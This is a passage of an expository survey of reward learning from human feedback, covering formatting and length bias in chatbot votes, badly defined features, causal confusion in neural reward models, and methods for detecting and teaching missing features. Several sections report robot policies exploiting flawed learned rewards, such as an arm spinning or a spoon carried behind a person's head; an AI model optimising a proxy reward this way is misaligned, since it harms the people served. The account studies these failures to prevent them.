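| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
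|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |

The last column comes from slightly fewer votes, but on the same set of votes the figure for bold still falls from 20.4% to 11.0%. The decline must come from overlap between the features. It is too consistent to be random variation, and the shrinkage described above can't explain it, because adding a feature that helps explain the votes should, by itself, make the other logistic weights larger.

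Little of this was visible in the overall fit. Adding length and language to the formatting features raised the share of votes classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Yet the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places from their unadjusted rank, including one that fell 48 places and another that rose 43.

The adjusted numbers can't be treated as the voters' real preferences because, as LMSYS points out, an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. If the model has no feature for quality, the weight on length includes some of the value of quality, and subtracting the effect of length then penalises good answers. Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting their rankings for formatting didn't bring them closer to any of seven capability benchmarks, though the differences were too small to show that the adjustment did harm. They conclude that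 separating taste from quality would take an experiment that varies an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed. We can therefore tell from the votes that inferred weights depend heavily on the feature list, but not how far any weight is from the truth.

### The definition of a feature matters too

A feature list can include everything a person cares about and still distort her inferred preferences if one of those things is measured in the wrong way. Suppose the owner minds only if the cup comes within 0.3 metres of the laptop. The right feature equals 1 inside that range and 0 outside it. Suppose its true weight is −2, but the designer supplies distance in metres instead. The owner compares three paths that pass the laptop at 0.1, 0.4 and 1 metre, judging each pair equally often. The best-fitting weight on distance is then about 1.65 per metre.

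| Comparison | Owner picks the farther path | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m against 0.1 m | 88% | 62% |
| 1 m against 0.1 m | 88% | 82% |
| 1 m against 0.4 m | 50% | 73% |

The learner gets the direction right, but it underestimates how much the first 0.3 metres matter and infers a desire for extra distance that the owner doesn't have. An arm that plans with this reward will tilt the cup or take longer to gain distance she doesn't value.

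The error is worse when a person wants a middle value. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, simulate a pilot chasing another jet. Their reward includes the term −|distance − 20|, so the best distance is 20. A linear reward with plain distance as its feature can only favour being closer or farther away. If the examples fall evenly on both sides of 20, the fitted weight is zero and distance appears not to matter. If most of them are above 20, the learned reward favours getting closer even to the point of colliding with the other jet.

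One study suggests that such errors can hide differences between people. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, asked 15 licensed drivers to compare simulated car trajectories. The designers supplied four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. With only these features, the best trajectories for 14 of the 15 drivers were almost identical. The researchers then added one feature computed by a neural network, which they trained on each driver's answers. Predictions on new comparisons improved by 2% to 21% for 14 of the drivers, and the best trajectories became more varied.

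The network received only the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. The designers had computed their four features from nearly the same quantities, so much of the gain probably came from better-shaped features. For one driver, the learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, while the designers' heading feature fell off gently on either side. Distance alone could not show whether the other car was in front or behind. When the researchers gave the network an input that showed this, they found that this driver preferred to be ahead.

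Two reasonable definitions of the same idea can produce weights with opposite signs. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety of vocabulary first as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and then as the average of that ratio over a moving window of 50 words. Higher values lowered the odds of winning by 26.3% on the first measure and raised them by 16.8% on the second. The first ratio falls automatically as an answer gets longer, so its weight reflects length as well as vocabulary.

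Length can be defined in several ways. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, though the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference and found that an increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among short answers but only 6.3% among long ones. A proportional measure would probably describe these voters better.

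Even when no feature is missing, the choice of units can distort the inferred preferences if the learner has a prior, an assumption about which weights are likely before it receives any data. Without a prior, switching from metres to centimetres divides the weight by 100 and leaves every prediction unchanged. A common prior favours small weights by penalising the sum of their squares. In centimetres, the same preference has a weight 100 times smaller, so its penalty is 10,000 times smaller. If height is in centimetres and distance is in metres, and the two are correlated, the learner will attribute too much of the owner's behaviour to height.

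Duplicate features have a similar effect. If the designer lists height twice, the learner can split a weight of w into two halves, and the prior's penalty on the same preference for height falls from w² to 2 × (w/2)² = w²/2. In practice, the duplicates are more likely to be near-copies, such as the height of the cup and the height of the gripper holding it.

Some priors also hide evidence that a feature is missing. Katz and colleagues defined their hand-coded features so that more is always better, and they did not allow negative weights. This is sensible if the list of features is complete. But if the same rule had applied to height in the case where its weight was estimated at −0.14, the estimate would have been zero. The designer would have seen a feature that doesn't seem to matter, whereas a weight with the wrong sign might have prompted a search for what was missing.

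## Does learning directly from raw observations solve the problem?

A designer who doubts the feature list can let the learner construct features itself, or drop the list and train a neural network on whatever the sensors record. Either approach is less likely to miss something important. But a learner that can use more of what it observes can also attribute people's choices to things unrelated to what they want. These mistakes tend to go unnoticed until a machine acts on the learned reward.

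### Building features out of simpler ones

The early methods kept the linear reward and automated part of the feature design. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2007) start with base features and add new ones when the reward fails to reproduce a demonstration. Their algorithm fits weights to the current features and plans a path. If the path differs from the demonstration, the algorithm trains a classifier on the base features to tell places on the two paths apart. The classifier's output for every cell of the map becomes a new feature, which lowers the reward along the planned path and raises it along the demonstrated one. The algorithm then repeats these steps.

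In one test, people drew routes on an aerial photograph. The base features were the brightness of each pixel and five blurred versions of the same image. A linear reward on these features did little better than drawing straight lines. The first feature the algorithm built was largely a road detector. The final reward beat a linear reward that used extra features engineers had designed for the imagery.

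The method never discards a feature, though. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) instead form logical combinations of features, such as "fast and near a police car", and keep the ones relevant to the demonstrated behaviour. On their own simulated highway, which had many irrelevant features, their method mispredicted 23% of a lawful driver's actions, compared with 27% for Ratliff and colleagues' method. The resulting cars drove at very different speeds. The driver averaged 2.41 and Levine and colleagues' car 2.31, while the other car averaged 1.07, close to the lowest speed of 1.

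Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use logical combinations, but infer how many are needed. They tested this in a grid world of coloured objects, where cells near the first colour were good if the second colour was also near and bad otherwise. Their method found both rules using four features, while Levine and colleagues' method produced 21. Anyone reading the formulas could see that two of the four included a third colour, which had no effect on the true reward.

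All three methods depend on the simple features they start from. Choi and Kim call it a "small assumption" that an expert supplies every simple feature that might influence the reward, but for the coffee cup, supplying those features is most of the original problem.

### A neural network in place of the list

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method but replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The update to the network's parameters θ is proportional to

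Σₛ (visits to s in the demonstrations − visits the current reward predicts) · ∂r(s)/∂θ.

The term in brackets shows which states should have a higher or lower reward, and the derivative converts this into changes to the parameters. For a linear reward, the derivative is φ(s), so the update reduces to the older rule of subtracting predicted features from demonstrated ones.

The network can learn rules that are awkward to express as logical combinations. In one test world, every cell is red or blue. A cell is good if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue, and bad if exactly five are. Wulfmeier and colleagues estimate that Choi and Kim's method would need 512 formulas for this, one for each colour pattern. The network reconstructed the reward with high accuracy.

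In another test, the network received only a record of which objects were in which cell, without prepared features, and had to learn the spatial relations itself. With enough extra demonstrations, it approached the performance it had reached with ideal features.

This input was only partly raw, because somebody had already divided the world into a regular grid and identified the objects. The algorithm also needs the probability that each action will lead to each state, since it solves the whole planning problem again at every update.

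In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) avoid that repeated planning by training networks to score a person's motion above slightly deformed copies of it. They compared this with a method that learns weights on fixed features, using a real robot arm and simulated people. When the list of features was complete, the networks did about as well on two tasks and worse on the third, keeping a cup upright. When the list contained only the distance to the goal, the networks did better at avoiding a laptop and keeping the cup upright, with no significant difference in staying close to the table. When the list contained no task features, the networks did better on all three tasks.

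A flexible reward protects against an incomplete list of features, but does somewhat worse when the list was adequate. The designer still chooses what the state records and how to deform the copies of each motion. If every copy of a smooth motion is also a little less smooth, the network may learn to reward smoothness.

### More ways to explain the same choice

If the only feature on the list is distance from the laptop, the learner at least can't wrongly conclude that the owner likes upright cups or curved paths. A network that receives the whole motion can make these mistakes, and a single demonstration can't rule them out.

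Comparisons can leave the same ambiguity. Suppose the owner's true reward is 2 × distance from the laptop, and the learner can use distance and curvature. In every training pair, the path farther from the laptop is also more curved, and on suitable scales the two differences are equal. Then any two weights that add up to 2 predict her choices equally well. With a weak prior that favours small weights, the learned weights will be 1 and 1.

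In that kitchen, the learned reward makes the same predictions as the true one. The predictions differ if the laptop is moved so that the curved path goes over it. The straight path is better by 1 on distance and worse by 1 on curvature, so the learner gives each path a 50% chance, but the owner would pick the straight one 88% of the time.

Some changes in the weights don't affect any prediction about the training data. The algebra is similar when a feature is missing, because some changes in the features then don't reach the learner. Unlike a missing feature, this problem can be fixed with data, but only data in which distance and curvature don't always vary together. A million more pairs from the first kitchen would leave the weights at 1 and 1. Curvature is a spurious feature in this example, and researchers call the learner's mistake causal confusion because the learner treats something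 that merely accompanies the reason for a choice as the reason itself.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage this does. Their networks received lists of positions, angles, velocities and forces rather than camera images. In the main experiments, a simulated robot had to move its fingertip to a target (Reacher), feed a person with a spoon (Feeding) or scratch an itch on a person's arm (Itch Scratching).

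Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label the comparisons. To get motions of varying quality, they replaced between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones. The largest training set contained all 52,326 pairs of 324 motions, and the test set contained 1,770 pairs of 60 other motions. After training a reward model on these labels, they used it to train a policy with reinforcement learning and scored that policy with the true reward. For comparison, they also trained a policy on the true reward.

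| Task and held-out accuracy | Policy trained on | Score under learned reward | Score under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding, 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching, 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

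The learned rewards ranked more than 90% of unseen pairs correctly but still led to bad policies. In each task, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain the failure.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. High joint speeds correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, so the network put a small positive weight on speed. In Feeding, nearly all the training motions approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction instead of reducing its distance from the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the face and behind the person's head. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a relevant feature, but the network learned the wrong function of it, much as designers sometimes define a relevant feature badly.

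Test accuracy does not reveal such errors because it measures only how often the model correctly ranks the two motions in a pair, and the test pairs resemble the training pairs. Many are easy because they compare a near-expert motion with a largely random one. An optimiser, however, searches through everything the robot can do, including motions unlike those in the training data. Suppose a learned reward wrongly gives 0.01 per unit of joint speed, and speeds in the training data differ by about 10 units. The error shifts a comparison by 0.1, which seldom reverses it. But an arm that spins at 1,000 units earns 10 from the error, perhaps more than it could get by reaching the target.

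More data had mixed effects. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%. In Reacher, it raised held-out accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The problem was much milder in Half Cheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. In that task, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one with the two larger datasets.

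### What makes the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs and the labels. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the force used, but the network also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing these distractors drastically improved the policy, which did worse the more of them remained. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the main error concerned the relevant feature just described.

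To study errors in the labels, they simulated people who choose noisily with β = 1, who discount the earlier parts of a motion, who skip pairs in which both motions are poor, or who give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies got much worse, but test accuracy stayed high, and for the noisy choosers and the skippers it was at least as high as with perfect labels. In one set of runs, fewer than 3% of the noisy choosers' labels were wrong, and adding data with the same share of errors seemed to make the policy worse.

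The researchers also measured the distance between learned and true rewards, where 0 means they are equivalent. On the motions in the Feeding training data, a reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect choices (0.136 against 0.165). On the motions that reinforcement learning produced, it was farther away (0.164 against 0.130), so a developer with access only to the training data would have picked the worse reward.

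Hiding relevant information hurt performance the most. In Feeding, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the learned reward had every relevant input. Without information about the food, success fell to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. Another policy that also couldn't observe the food succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. The reward model therefore needed this information to learn what people wanted, even though the robot could do the task without it.

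The Itch Scratching result counts most against doing without hand-crafted features. A scratch requires touching the right spot, moving far enough from the previous point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network received all the quantities needed to detect a scratch, but it still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a hand-crafted feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched.

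Two obvious fixes also failed. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made the results worse because the optimiser exploited flaws in the penalty. The other fix was to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changed. After 50 rounds, each adding ten new motions, test error was very low but the policy was still poor.

Feedback on a robot's current behaviour can still help in simpler tasks. Mehta and Losey found that their method did better with corrections alone than with demonstrations or comparisons alone, which they attribute to people correcting the robot arm step by step as it learned. If the learned reward favours curved paths, the arm's next path will curve, and the person can push it straight.

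### Choosing comparisons that separate the explanations

If two features always vary together, a learner could look for comparisons in which they don't. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to test this. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to its goal and stops there ends up with calm water, so a reward for calm water also fits the data. In the other three, the misleading cue is the goal's position or colour, which is usually the same in training but not in testing.

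The IMPEC method uses a network that represents its own uncertainty, and picks the recorded motion whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most. A person then compares this motion with a few others until its place in a single ranking from best to worst is clear. These few answers are enough to show how the motion compares with every motion already ranked.

On a task with lava to avoid, the average return over five runs rose from 8.7 with standard training to 17.7 with IMPEC, and the standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0. Standard training usually either learned the goal or missed it entirely, and IMPEC missed it less often. On the task with a shifting goal beside the lava, the return rose from 3.5 to 7.2. The gain was small when the agent had to fetch a key, and every method did badly when the agent had to find a door. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly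 strong.

The simulated answers also contained little noise. A wrong answer could misplace a motion and so produce many wrong comparisons. Because IMPEC only chooses among recorded motions, it can't separate the water from the goal unless some recording shows an agent standing still elsewhere.

### Asking people for their reasons

Recent work tries to separate the features that cause a preference from those that only correlate with it, inside the network itself. For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits what the network extracts from an answer into factors that should affect the reward and factors that shouldn't, such as length. This is difficult because when two features are perfectly correlated in the comparisons, the data can't show which one caused the preference.

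Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, get that information from a short reason attached to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the reward network turns each motion into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part along ψ and a part perpendicular to it:

φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + φ⊥.

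Training then pushes the network to predict the choice from the part along ψ. The stricter of two versions also requires the network to assign about the same reward to the perpendicular parts of the two motions.

In the main test, a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for testing. The table shows how often rewards trained on camera images ranked the motions correctly after the swap.

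| Task | One task, no reasons | Four tasks, no reasons | Four tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 5% | 59% | 98% |

An accuracy of 5% means the network had learned the colour almost perfectly. The same single-task method scored 87% on pulling when it received the physical state instead of images, so rawer input made the confusion far worse. Training on four tasks helped even without reasons, because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two.

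Reasons also helped when only some of the choices had them. On the task of picking up a cube, using state data, accuracy was 82% after training on two tasks with reasons for every pair, and 78% with reasons for a quarter of the pairs. A reward trained on that task alone, without reasons, reached 54%. The gain was smaller, from 55% to 66%, on a new task that required combining what the network had learned from three others.

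These results change the answer when someone can say what mattered. A program generated all the choices and reasons from the true reward, so every reason in the cube test was correct. Hwang and colleagues note that reasons from real people may be noisy or costly to collect. The method also brings back part of the work that raw input was supposed to remove, because the person giving the reason has to name the feature.

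## Can a learner notice that its features are inadequate?

People can't explain everything they show a robot, so it would help if the robot could tell when its features fail to account for what somebody is doing. Ordinary Bayesian uncertainty doesn't reveal this, because it only compares candidate rewards with each other. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of candidates, and each demonstration shifts probability towards the ones that explain it better. If they are all wrong, the least bad one still ends up with most of the probability.

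Suppose the coffee arm has two candidate explanations of what its owner wants. Either she cares only about the cup's distance from the laptop, or she cares only about keeping the cup close to the table. She actually wants hot coffee kept away from her body, which the arm doesn't measure. There are three possible paths.

| Path | Distance from laptop | Closeness to table |
|---|---|---|
| Wide of the laptop | 1 | 0 |
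| Low over the table | 0 | 1 |
| Around the owner | 0.3 | 0.1 |

She demonstrates the third path. With β fixed at 5, the noisily rational model gives that path a probability of e^1.5 / (e^5 + e^0 + e^1.5) = 2.9% under the laptop reward and 1.1% under the table reward. Both probabilities are low, but Bayes' rule uses only their ratio, so even odds become 73% for the laptop and 27% for the table. After five identical demonstrations, the arm assigns 99% probability to the laptop reward.

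### Situational confidence

In their 2020 paper on misspecification, Bobu and colleagues stop fixing β and infer it together with the weights:

b′(w, β) ∝ P(demonstration | w, β) · b(w, β),

where b is the learner's belief before the demonstration and b′ its belief afterwards. They call β the robot's situational confidence. If it is low under every candidate reward, none of them explains what the person did. The weight vectors must all have length 1, because doubling the weights and halving β would otherwise give the same predictions, and the values of β would not be comparable.

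In the example, let β be either 5 or 0, where 0 means that the owner picks at random. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 25%.

| Reward | β | Probability of the demonstration | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 5 | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Table | 5 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Laptop | 0 | 33.3% | 47.2% |
| Table | 0 | 33.3% | 47.2% |

The arm now assigns 94% probability to β = 0, while its probability for the laptop reward has risen only from 50% to 51%. After five such demonstrations, the latter is 50%. If she had instead steered well clear of the laptop twice, the arm would assign 90% probability to the laptop reward and 81% to β = 5. A robot that infers a low β can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and continue.

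Bobu and colleagues tried this with 12 people, who guided a seven-joint robot arm holding a cup from a shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The arm's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and approximated the set of possible paths with 1,500 samples.

When the instruction was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations each produced the right weights with high confidence. Two people came too close to the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the most likely β from about 100 to about 1, though the weights were still right. When the instruction was to keep the cup away from one's own body, which the arm had no feature for, the belief spread evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β. The method worked as intended in both cases.

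It did less well in the other two cases. With a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the arm inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. It detected that its features were inadequate only when people took the shortest way around themselves, ignoring the laptop. In the last case, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and the arm had a feature for that. But the feature added up the distance at every point along the path, so the ideal motion dropped straight to the tabletop and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy, and the arm needed all 12 to settle on the right weights.

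### Judging a push

A correction arrives while the arm is moving, when there is no time to update a belief over every combination of weights and β. Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on effort. The arm works out how the push u changes its known features, and then searches for u*, the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. Its estimate of β is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

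where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ says how much people dislike effort. If the only known feature is height above the table and the owner pushes straight down, u* is nearly as large as u and β̂ is high. If she twists the gripper to straighten the cup and lowers it slightly by accident, a light tap would have lowered it just as much, so β̂ is low.

For instance, take k = 7, λ = 1 and a push of size 10. If the smallest equivalent push is 9.5, β̂ is about 0.36, and if it is 2, β̂ is about 0.036. The estimate depends on force as well as direction, since doubling both pushes divides β̂ by four. The researchers therefore don't interpret its absolute size. They collected pushes whose purpose they knew, recorded how β̂ was distributed for known and unknown features, and used these distributions to estimate p, the probability that the known features explain a new push. The arm then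 multiplies its usual update for corrections by p, so when p is 0 it learns nothing from the push.

The calibration data came from another 12 people, who each made single pushes to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or its angle. β̂ was significantly higher when the arm had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to change a feature the arm lacked still noticeably changed the features it had, so learning from every push would have taught the arm something false.

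In the main user study, 12 participants corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The arm had the relevant feature in one version of each problem and lacked it in the other, and every participant used both the fixed-β and the estimated-β method. The outcome measure was regret, the gap between the features of the arm's path and those of the ideal path. When the feature was missing, estimating β reduced regret significantly (p = 0.001), and the weights varied less during learning. When the feature was present, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they did not rate the arm as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

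This is good evidence that a robot can avoid learning the wrong thing from a push it can't explain, but weaker evidence about features that nobody anticipated. The missing features in the user study were the table and the cup's angle, and the calibration pushes had covered both.

### Clumsy people and flexible models

Confidence may be low because a feature is missing, because the person is clumsy, or because the person chooses in a way that the noisily rational model doesn't describe. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human choice. An omitted feature makes even a perfectly consistent person look noisy, so the value of β alone can't identify the cause.

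The arm may also have the right feature in a form that works only where it was trained. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) considers an arm that learned to avoid a laptop in one position and then encounters it in another. When the known features don't explain a push there, the arm shifts both the planned and the corrected path back to the laptop's old position and estimates β again. In the paper's simulated example, the known features were zero along both paths at the new position. After the shift, the push was explained by a drop in the laptop feature, which counts as a penalty, from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one. The arm could then move the feature along with the laptop, and it would ask for a new feature only if no shift helped. Without this check, it would keep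 adding near-copies of features it already had. The method assumes that each push concerns one feature, and someone has to tune the threshold between high and low confidence.

A flexible model has the opposite problem, since its confidence may never drop. Suppose the arm's model in the first example also includes a reward for curved paths, and the path around the owner scores 1 for curvature while the other two score 0. With β = 5, this reward gives her demonstration a probability of 98.7%. After five demonstrations, the arm assigns about 99% probability to her liking curves and β being high. It is as wrong as the fixed-β learner was, and its confidence check does not detect the error. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental limit for expressive models. The only remedy they see is more varied data, so that no single wrong reward can explain all of it.

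An older test shows how quickly flexibility makes inadequate features harder to detect. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders and infers from them what its owner wants. If the robot fits its weights to a single order by maximum likelihood, that order will be the best action under the fitted weights whenever any weights could make it best. For some orders, no such weights exist. For example, if three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no linear reward makes the middle one best. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period and counts how often an order is not the best action under the weights fitted to it. If this happens often, the robot's features are probably wrong, and it keeps obeying.

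In simulations with ten actions and ten true features, a robot with this check earned more than one without it when features were missing, and just as much when none were. This success is partly due to geometry. Ten random points in ten dimensions are all corners of the shape they span, so every action is best for some weights, and even a careless owner can't cause a false alarm. The same is true in nine dimensions, so the check can't detect the loss of a single feature. With few features and many actions, it would detect more missing features, but more human errors would also cause false alarms.

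Milli and colleagues also found that a robot with missing features could do worse than one that blindly obeyed, while a robot with superfluous features still did better than the obedient one. They conclude that having too many features is far safer than having too few. However, their extra features varied at random, so none could become a spurious proxy for a real one. A longer list of features also makes a missing one harder to detect.

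### Treating a written reward as evidence

These checks require a person to do something the robot can't explain, but a robot in a new place may have to act before that happens. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants in the environments she had in mind. In the paper's example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She never thinks of lava, which the robot later encounters.

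Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and φ̃ the average feature totals that a robot following w̃ would collect in the training environment. The probability that she would write w̃ if her true weights were w is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃).

A designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she values in training. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about w. In practice, this belief is approximated by working out how w̃ makes the robot behave in training, then running maximum-entropy IRL as if β people had demonstrated that behaviour.

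If the training environment had no lava, a robot behaves the same there whatever weight its reward function gives lava. The designer's reward function is then no evidence about that weight, so the robot's belief about it does not change. Suppose that belief gives equal odds to +5 and −5 per cell, and a shortcut across three lava cells saves travel worth 2 points. The expected weight on lava is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise its reward under the worst plausible weights. The shortcut then scores −15 + 2 = −13, and the robot goes around.

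"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a feature for lava, it reliably avoided the lava, although the designer had given no thought to that feature's weight. When two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings in the test, the robot headed for a target that both sensors detected.

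A harder version had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements whose values depended on the terrain. The robot still avoided lava, because lava produced unfamiliar measurements whose weights training had not determined. Results were much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as a target, and the reward function then could not distinguish lava from a real target.

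Inverse reward design therefore needs an input that responds to the new thing, even if nobody has named it, and a true reward that the candidates can at least approximate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot's features were the terrain's red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would come close to the right one. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also takes the features as given, whether they are hand-coded or learned by another technique. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava.

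### Finding the weights that nobody taught

A weight can remain unclear even when its feature varied a great deal in the demonstrations. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass the laptop at all sorts of distances, though she would rather the arm stayed away from it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

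P(path) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ Φᵢ(path) ).

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the demonstrations, so they look the same whether the demonstrator didn't care about the laptop (wᵢ = 0) or wasn't paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0).

A feature that a demonstrator controls carefully varies little from one demonstration to the next, while a neglected one varies a lot. What counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who do and don't optimise each one and record how much it varies in both cases. They then compare the real demonstrations with these records to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model removes features that look irrelevant to the task before the robot names the remaining ones, for example by stating that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests demonstrations that focus on them.

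In simulation, this recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random. In a study with a real arm and 12 people, demonstrations that followed such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018. Much of the benefit came from the learner knowing which feature each new demonstration was about. When the researchers gave the demonstrations from every condition the same special weighting, the differences were no longer significant. Some participants also thought they were being asked to keep the arm as far from the laptop as possible, while others thought they should show a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer.

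In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot sorts its features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the weights of the well-taught features, discards what they seemed to show about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of motions whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Nearly all the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the two motions tend to differ in those. The comparison can also come with an explanation of which features to look at, and the robot then treats the person's answer as evidence about those features alone.

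The sorted starting belief led to rewards 13.0% better than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten, averaged over 20 simulated set-ups. The largest gain in any set-up was 30.8%, after four questions. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage. Explanations helped early on, but with a single neglected feature the benefit later declined, because answers about one feature give no information about how to balance it against the rest.

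Twelve people then answered ten questions per task. The sorted belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants found questions with explanations easier, but did not significantly prefer them. The comparisons scored 3.8 for physical demand on a standard workload scale, against 31.7 for the demonstrations in the earlier study. But in both studies the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the results with people support the use of these questions without showing that the robot can detect a neglected feature. The researchers also gave participants their objectives, which guaranteed that the neglected feature mattered to them.

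The variance test can fail in a case where inverse reward design does not. If the laptop stood at the edge of the room during every demonstration, its distance from the cup may hardly have varied, and the test would wrongly count this as evidence that the demonstrator was carefully controlling that distance.

A more basic limit is that both papers assume a candidate feature set. The robot can measure how much a feature varies only if the feature is on the list, so the method can find unclear weights but not missing features. If the owner was steering around her cat and the list doesn't include the cat, the test may flag distance to the laptop as neglected, and the robot will ask about the laptop. Her answers will make that weight more accurate but won't mention the cat. The language model can only shorten the list further. Its instructions are to keep a feature if a typical person would expect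 trouble from ignoring it, and to drop it when in doubt, so an owner with an unusual concern may lose a feature that the designer included.

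## Can people teach a missing feature directly?

When a robot can't explain a person's push using the features it has, it needs to learn the missing one. It could ask for demonstrations of the whole task and train a neural network on them, but each demonstration reflects everything the person cares about at once. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) propose that the person give a short lesson on the missing feature alone. Their method, FERL, learns the feature from that lesson, then uses the original push to estimate how much weight the feature should get.

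### From a trace to a feature

The lesson consists of feature traces. A feature trace is a movement that starts where the feature is strong and ends where it is weak, without the feature ever increasing along the way. To teach the arm about the laptop, the owner places the gripper over the middle of the laptop and leads it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights. She never has to give the feature a numerical value, which people do unreliably.

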